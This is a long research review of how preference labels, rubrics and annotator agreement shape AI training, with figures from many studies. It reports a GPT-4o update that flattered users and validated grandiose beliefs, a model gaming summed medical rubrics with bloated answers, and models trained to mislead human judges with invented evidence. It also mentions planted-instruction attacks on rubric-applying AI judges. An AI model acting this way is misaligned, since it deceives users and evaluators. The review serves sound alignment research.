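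The eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tried also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher-level answer in 89% of pairs when comparing them, but in only 47% when scoring them against the rubric. Penalties were part of the problem for GPT-5.4, which gave better answers more points but also deducted more from them for faults. Its rubric scores ranked the answers much more accurately once the researchers removed the deductions.

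### What JudgmentBench can't settle

The rubrics may have been wrong for this task. When the researchers compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of those criteria matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness. An answer could therefore show better judgment or more nuance and gain few points for it.

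Rubrics written by experts aren't always good either. In an experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared three kinds of rubric for research questions. Rubrics assembled from the contents of many reports won 70% of their comparisons, while human-written ones won 28%. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap in JudgmentBench.

The quality levels are a bigger problem, because an answer counted as "excellent" if Claude had been told to make it excellent. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear.

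Above all, the better answers were longer. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer came from the higher level, so always picking the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues followed up with 12 of the original lawyers and 300 pairs, keeping each excellent answer and regenerating the weaker one to be longer. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

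A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that comes with length and a part Q that doesn't:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. Under this model, lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long. That is only slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores, which length may also have raised.

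Preferring longer answers may be reasonable, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. Rewriting an answer to hit a word count may also change more than its length. The estimate is imprecise too, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share unrelated to length. Still, the result weakens the argument that comparisons capture subtle legal quality that rubrics miss. The lawyers were faster when comparing, but that could be because they were choosing by length.

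The advantage of comparisons over rubrics was also smallest among the most experienced lawyers. Those with 20 or more years of practice favoured the higher level in 56% of comparisons, against 51% with rubrics. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74% and 56%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or disagreed with Claude about what makes an answer excellent.

### Evidence from schools

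Education researchers have debated the same choice for longer. They call the pairwise method comparative judgement and use it to grade essays and other work that is hard to mark consistently. *Comparative judgement in education research* recommends it for varied work that no single rubric could score, such as answers to different exam questions. The resulting scale is more reliable when the pieces differ more.

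The use of comparative judgement in high-stakes exams is more controversial. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) object in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that the method has spread despite relatively little research. Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* by summarizing a decade of research on the method's validity and reliability.

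Even if the defenders are right, the results don't carry over directly to training data for language models. School studies typically compare each essay with many others and pool the judgments into a final score. A preference dataset usually compares a response with just one alternative, and three to five people at most may see the pair. We can infer little about the reliability of any single label from the reliability of a pooled ranking.

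### When single scores work better

Comparisons are a poor choice when each item can be clearly judged on its own. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) aimed to train a reward model to spot defects in AI-generated video, such as deformed bodies and impossible physics. Five annotators judged videos both ways, and they agreed 77% of the time when marking each video as pass or fail but only 55% of the time when comparing pairs.

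The raw figures exaggerate the difference because, judging by the published kappas, guessing would produce about 55% agreement on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. A smaller gap remains after correction for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs. Asking which of two videos is better forces annotators to invent a difference when the two are about equally good.

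The researchers could still train with a Bradley–Terry loss by treating every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. This gave them many pairs without asking anyone to compare two videos. Pairing videos across prompts works because a deformed hand is a defect whatever the prompt was, but it would make less sense for humour or tone.

Finer scales don't have this advantage. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier video dataset that used a multi-level rating scale, where agreement in one trial was barely above chance. People could probably agree that a video was broken, but not on whether to rate it a 3 or a 4.

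### Rubrics as a training signal

Rubrics have become a serious alternative to preference labels in training, mainly because AI judges can apply them at scale. With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria a response met, correct a criterion that causes problems, and reuse the rest on the next model. A preference label allows none of this unless the annotator also writes a reason.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used AI models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually from a reference answer. In the simplest version of their method, an AI judge checks each criterion and the reward is

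reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these rewards scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's 1–10 ratings. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The best results came from a hybrid in which the judge read the rubric but gave one overall rating.

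In a separate test on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics that an AI wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for models trained with physician-written rubrics. When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. Expert knowledge still mattered, but it could come from a good reference answer instead of a hand-written rubric. Yang and colleagues doubt that this holds in fields such as law, where experts dispute the reference answers.

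None of these experiments compared rubrics with human preference labels, since the baselines used ratings from an AI judge. Yang and colleagues do cite instruction-following research in which models trained with rubrics outperformed those trained with preference-based reward models. Rubrics can also complement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that did better with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones than with either method alone.

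The main weakness of rubrics is in adding up the points. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics concerns a patient with severe acidosis. The formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the safe course is to give only about 150 in the first four hours. A response that recommended the full 780 would miss what the question was testing, yet it could still earn 8 of the 22 available points for using the formula and the patient's data.

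A model in training can learn to exploit this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on summed medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

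The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it and avoided a specified serious failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but the score was still well below the untrained model's. The problem was less severe in writing and dialogue, where AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained on summed rubrics to the untrained one. Summing seems most dangerous when one decision matters more than everything else in the answer.

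AI judges that apply rubrics can also be manipulated. According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), attacks that planted instructions in an answer succeeded against such judges 56.9% of the time on average.

### Choosing a format

Comparisons are the best choice when people can recognise quality but can't easily say what it consists of, as with a story, a joke or the tone of an apology. They also suit a choice between two models, where only the order matters. Annotators should record how strong each preference is, because training can use that information. When the goal is to find the best of several systems, pooling many quick comparisons will make up for a modest error rate in each.

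Ratings are better than comparisons for decisions that need a threshold, such as which responses to keep in a dataset or whether a model is good enough to release. When the standard is clear, a pass-or-fail judgment may be more reliable than a five-point scale or a comparison.

Rubrics make sense when someone has to justify the verdict, or when an AI judge will grade thousands of responses to the same prompts. Reuse justifies the effort of writing them, so they are not worth writing for prompts that will appear only once. Essential requirements should be conditions for passing rather than a few points in a total.

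Scoring and comparing also work well together. HelpSteer2-Preference got its best reward model by combining ratings with comparisons, and its annotators had already read both responses before comparing them. An AI judge can also use a rubric to compare two answers. According to the review of legal grading, this worked as well on US law exams as scoring each answer separately. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes training methods that run tournaments, in which a judge uses a rubric to compare several responses to one prompt and the results become rewards.

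## How often do annotators agree, and what does agreement show?

When two people compare the same pair of responses, they typically choose the same one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure has changed little since 2020, but it depends on the task, how researchers count ties, and which labels they drop before measuring.

### Published figures since 2019

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired annotators only 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators compare two texts at a time and worked closely with them. These annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the researchers who wrote their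 instructions agreed with one another at the same rate.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better annotators. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among contractors who had passed their screening test and 77.3% among a separate group who had taken no test. The test selected for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which is an obvious reason for people to agree more.

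In the same period, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time. This figure does not measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them. They had selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and never filtered them by agreement.

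Recent studies cover a wider range of tasks. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupation, taking over an hour per comparison on average. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Crowdworkers for *SHARD* (2026) chose the more helpful of two responses or called a tie. Annotators for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) followed a tightly defined protocol with four labels, two of them for different kinds of tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets.

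| Source | Year | What people compared | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Four texts | Researchers | 60% (guessing: 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries | Hired annotators | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Responses to user requests | Screened and unscreened contractors | 73% and 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Chatbot replies | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
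| *GDPval* | 2025 | Professional work | Experts in the occupation | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | MultiPref responses | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | HelpSteer2 responses | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | Persuasive arguments | Annotators who passed attention checks | 56% (alpha 0.12) |
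| *SHARD* | 2026 | Helpfulness of responses | Crowdworkers | Kappa 0.48 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 2026 | Pairs under a strict protocol | Three annotators | Kappa 0.71 |

Agreement seems to depend more on the task than on the year or the annotators' qualifications. Professionals who spent an hour on each comparison agreed no more often than contractors comparing summaries of Reddit posts. People judging persuasiveness agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement varied almost as much within Stiennon and colleagues' project as it did across studies. Researchers there agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or people may have given way to whoever argued best.

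### Ties and chance

In much apparent disagreement, one person sees a small difference between the answers and the other sees none. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The study left out the person who agreed least with the others, and the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68.

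The measured agreement rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Two people who compared AI-generated research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of experts and a group hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. They gave the same answer on 70% of all pairs and on 77% after the researchers set aside ties. The groups chose opposite responses on only 6.5% of the pairs in that second calculation, so one group must have called a tie on the remaining 16.5%. Among pairs where both groups chose a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5).

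Excluding ties is reasonable for measuring how often people contradict each other, but it also removes the closest pairs, where a forced choice would be least reliable. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so their 73% agreement rate doesn't cover every pair that annotators saw.

Correcting for chance can mislead too. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but given how often each accepted pairs, they would be expected to agree 99.5% of the time by chance, so their kappa was 0. Here, a kappa of 0 shows only that there were almost no bad pairs to detect. When one answer is this common, readers need both the raw agreement and kappa.

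### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference scored each pair from −3 to +3, and Wang and colleagues reported agreement at three stages of cleaning:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw preferences | 0.489 |
| The three closest scores for each pair, without the 10% of pairs where even these spanned more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without the further 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

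About 30% of the pairs were removed, along with the outlying judgments on many of the remaining pairs. The annotators themselves did not come to agree more often.

This effect can make even random scores look like strong agreement. If three annotators ignore the responses and each pick one of the six scores at random, their kappa is 0. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of scores, 60 span no more than two points, and in 54 of those all three scores favor the same response. On the pairs that are kept, the weighted kappa is 0.83, or 0.76 if the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point instead of two.

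If three annotators had guessed, 72% of the pairs would have been discarded. NVIDIA discarded only 10% at this stage, which suggests that its annotators were not guessing. But a low discard rate doesn't prove this, because if five people guessed, three would always prefer the same response, with scores within two points of one another, and the rule would discard no pairs. The raw kappa of 0.489 is therefore the best evidence of real agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference.

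Wang and colleagues credit the filtered kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference partly to strict recruitment and quality control, but that figure alone can't show how much these contributed. It measures how uniform the published labels are. The raw kappa, calculated before filtering, is a better guide to how often two qualified people will agree on a new pair.

A reader who meets an agreement figure should ask:

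- Whose choices does it compare: annotators with one another, or annotators with researchers?
- Could people call a tie, and did the researchers count those pairs?
- How much agreement would guessing produce?
- How many pairs and individual judgments did the researchers drop first?
- How many pairs and people does the figure rest on?

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each annotator finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

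agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% implies that q, each annotator's accuracy, is about 0.76, and agreement of 73% implies about 0.84. Accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because two annotators disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. At 73% agreement, the equation also has a second solution, q of about 0.16, because two people who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong.

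A model that predicts human choices can therefore match annotators more often than they match one another. A model that always found the right answer would match an annotator 84% of the time, even if annotators matched one another only 73% of the time. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the choices of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who labeled its training data did.

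The formula also assumes that both people are equally accurate, which is doubtful for Anthropic's 63%. With accuracies q₁ and q₂, the relation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1) × (2q₂ − 1)

The crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time, and 63% of the time if the researchers were always right.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. If 46% of the pairs in a dataset were obvious to everyone and annotators guessed at random on the rest, they would agree on 73% of the pairs. Each annotator would also be right on 73%, not the 84% that the formula gives. In general, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 73% to 84%, as long as annotators are never more likely to be wrong than right on a pair.

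Shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, are a more serious problem because they break the assumption that annotators err independently. Anthropic's researchers noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, since nobody expected them to check facts thoroughly. High agreement on such pairs would be a sign of a shared error.

Finally, there may be no right answer. If 84% of people prefer one poem to another, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. The arithmetic is the same, but q is now the share of people who prefer the more popular poem. An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether people disagreed because they were careless or because their tastes differ.

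### Do people agree with themselves?

Showing someone the same pair again helps to separate the two. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on stored personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%.

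| First choice | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |

The participants had written the queries themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. They could answer "about the same", so some of the other 24 cases may be changes to that answer rather than reversals. The sample is small. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unstable for testing their models and kept only the strong ones.

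*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were overall, in meaning and in form, using a five-point scale. They later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order, giving 24 repeats for each of the three questions. Depending on the question, annotators gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of the 24 repeats, and they never moved by more than one point. Different annotators were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.61.

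Rating similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite and may be easier to do consistently, so the contrast with *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't establish how stable preferences usually are. But Qiu and colleagues' results show that people can disagree with one another while each applies their own standards consistently.

A project that measures both kinds of agreement can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference on each pair but sometimes records the wrong choice, with the same chance of a slip each time. Then

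2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × consistency − 1) × (2 × match − 1)

where consistency is how often one person repeats a choice, and match is how often two people's settled preferences coincide. Take a project with 73% agreement. If people repeat their own choices 90% of the time, their settled preferences match on about 79% of pairs, and most of the disagreement is real. With 80% consistency, the match is 88%. If people repeat themselves only 73% of the time, slips alone can explain every disagreement, and two people may want exactly the same thing.

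### Why annotators choose differently

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues selected pairs where annotators had preferred opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of them and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

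| Cause | Example of a disputed pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
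| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum written in garbled text | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
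| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length, format, taste and complexity all concern the style of the response. An annotator who wants a quick answer about a necklace and one who wants a buying guide are both doing the job properly. Better instructions could settle some of these disagreements, for instance by specifying what kind of user to imagine, but not those about taste, such as which nonsense poem is funnier.

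Annotators can disagree even about errors. One may miss a mistake that another catches, or both may see it and differ on how much it matters.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Zhang and colleagues found that individual preferences or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of disputed pairs. They argue that the dissenting labels in most disputed pairs are therefore not noise, although most training methods treat them that way. If they are right, merging the labels keeps developers from learning that many users will dislike the winning response.

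They trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings from merged HelpSteer2 labels. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when no annotator had opposed the majority's choice, and 1.34 points apart when annotators had strong preferences for opposite responses. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favour one response almost as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Training the reward model on every individual label and having it predict a spread of scores instead of one number improved detection of disputed pairs by 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

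The taxonomy is weaker evidence about what caused the disagreements. Many pairs of responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a length difference in a disputed pair doesn't prove that anyone cared about it. Annotators might have found the two responses equally good and picked one almost at random. The researchers' sorting was also only moderately reliable, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 when three of them labelled the same samples. Showing the same annotators the disputed pairs again would be a better test, because people who like short answers should choose the short one again, while people who picked at random will often switch.

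In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, that some annotators have no preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently when asked again. In PRISM, a dataset of 0–100 ratings, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the content contained nothing to have a stable preference about. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can look either balanced or evasive, got 87 and then 54 from the same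 annotator.

They chose these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. In PRISM, the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to about 20% of 683 repeated or nearly identical items. A slider from 0 to 100 also leaves more room for inconsistency than a choice between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. But pairwise choices can be shallow too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 39 of 50 people didn't notice any of the four times researchers swapped their choice.

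Labels from inconsistent annotators may not average out in a large dataset as random noise would. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This could mean that inconsistent judgments make a dataset too permissive. It could also be partly an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

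Annotators who each choose consistently may still disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement could be mistaken for a difference in values. More explicit criteria can help. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators agreed more often on which piece of writing was better when they first scored five separate qualities, such as logic and readability.

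How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again, the developer should give their labels less weight or collect more. If they repeat their choices but read the instructions differently, the developer should revise the instructions. It is reasonable to treat disagreement as information about what different people want only if they understand the question in the same way and still make opposite choices. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to keep every individual judgment, repeat some of the pairs, and ask annotators how they understood the question.

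## What sways annotators apart from the quality of the answer?

To find a bias that every annotator on a project shares, researchers have to change one feature of a response, such as its length or tone, and see whether the judgments change. Measuring agreement between annotators or showing them the same pair again can't reveal such a bias.

### Length and formatting

In the most recent test of length, the 2026 follow-up to JudgmentBench, lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answers fell from 70% to 44% when the weaker answers were longer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a limit to the effect. Crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and their ratings rose with length until the responses became repetitive.

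Some of the preference for long, neatly formatted answers comes from the instructions. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference rank formatting third, after instruction-following and correctness but ahead of clarity, and tell annotators to prefer better formatting even if the user did not ask for any. In their example of a "slightly better" response, two answers explain photosynthesis correctly. The preferred one is about twice as long and uses numbered stages and bullet points, and the sample justification praises its style, formatting and additional facts. The guidelines also tell annotators to penalise unnecessary length, but an annotator who learns from the example will probably favour longer answers.

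Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce in training than a bias towards flattery. A developer can count words and bullet points and check whether these counts predict the labels.

### Confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about style. Some were to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, and others were to answer authoritatively, as if it were an expert. Crowdworkers, who had been told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the responses. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

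| Style requested | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and reversed the accuracy ranking. They counted the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers counted the most. Collecting more judgments of this kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

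The researchers checked only roughly 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from a handful of responses. The cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither problem can explain why crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative responses when the researchers found them in about a quarter. The crowdworkers were untrained and judged models from 2023. Trained annotators with more time might do better.

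Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate the overall quality of the responses, and found a correlation of 0.68 between quality and perceived assertiveness. The correlation doesn't show whether sounding confident raised the ratings or good answers sounded more confident. Crowdworkers' judgment of one flaw also seemed to affect their judgment of others. When shown a response written for a different prompt, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, though its facts were no less accurate.

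Asking annotators to look for errors before giving an overall score makes the score depend more on those errors. NVIDIA's annotators similarly rate correctness before comparing two responses. However, this only helps with errors they notice.

### Agreement and flattery

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who analysed the comparisons that Anthropic had published the year before. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well with a reward model sometimes made it less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

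The analysis used existing labels, so the agreeable responses may have been better in ways it didn't measure. The effect may also have been stronger because Anthropic's annotators were judging replies to their own messages.

Even a small bias in the labels can matter, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) studies how a bias in preference data can grow stronger in the trained model.

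### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered this after it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), quotes a reply that described a user with grandiose beliefs as "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

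OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 0.6 points ahead. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours the candid reply only if

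0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.6 × w

The two sides are equal when w, the weight on user ratings, is 25%. Training favours candour when the weight is 20% and flattery when it is 30%, even though the users' tastes are the same in both cases.

User feedback also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. If users prefer to be flattered, comparisons based on their preferences will favor the more flattering model.

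In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a release over such problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no figures for how much the thumbs ratings contributed, and it suspected that changes to the model's memory and training data also contributed. The episode is strong evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence that user ratings alone caused the fault.

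### Position and opening words

Position can sway people's choices even between identical items. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they described differences in quality that didn't exist.

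In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, as one would expect if position mattered mainly in close cases. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings also favored the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because annotators saw the responses in the same order when rating them.

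Projects can test for position bias by showing each pair in both orders to different people. Many simply randomise the order instead. Position bias will still make some labels wrong, but those errors won't consistently favour one model or style.

There is less evidence on the effect of opening words. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the start of a response has too much influence on the preference, as a common problem in preference data. But the 2025 study he cites is about reward models and doesn't establish how strongly openings influence people. A direct test would change only the first sentence of each response.

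### Errors that annotators can't see

Annotators can reward accuracy only if they can recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when they can't. The researchers trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

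People then judged what the models produced before and after this training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
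|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 41% and 48% | 47% and 70% |
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 43% and 59% | 41% and 65% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31% and 46% | 30% and 48% |

After the models were trained, people approved of the models' work more often because of the training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more correct. In the second reading setup, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. People still tried as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

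Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize as wrong, for example because they started with one answer and ended with the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs that the models wrote after training had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on their own three to five tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

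A later critique casts doubt on how the models learned this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the reading passages short. In about 86–88% of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it's unsurprising that it learned to persuade instead.

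Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. With a newer model and more realistic settings, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two setups, though they found that the code had also cut off about 35% of the programming prompts. They still accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

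The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models deceptive. The human judgments are still informative, because people accepted 70% of one model's wrong answers while they had the passage in front of them. If annotators can't check an answer in the time they have, they will reward convincing mistakes. This is most likely to matter when a model can't easily get the answer right.

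### Do annotators know why they chose?

Many projects ask annotators for written reasons, which might reveal such influences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the results look reassuring:

| What the reason mentioned | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| How informative the response was | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| How well written it was | 38.0% |
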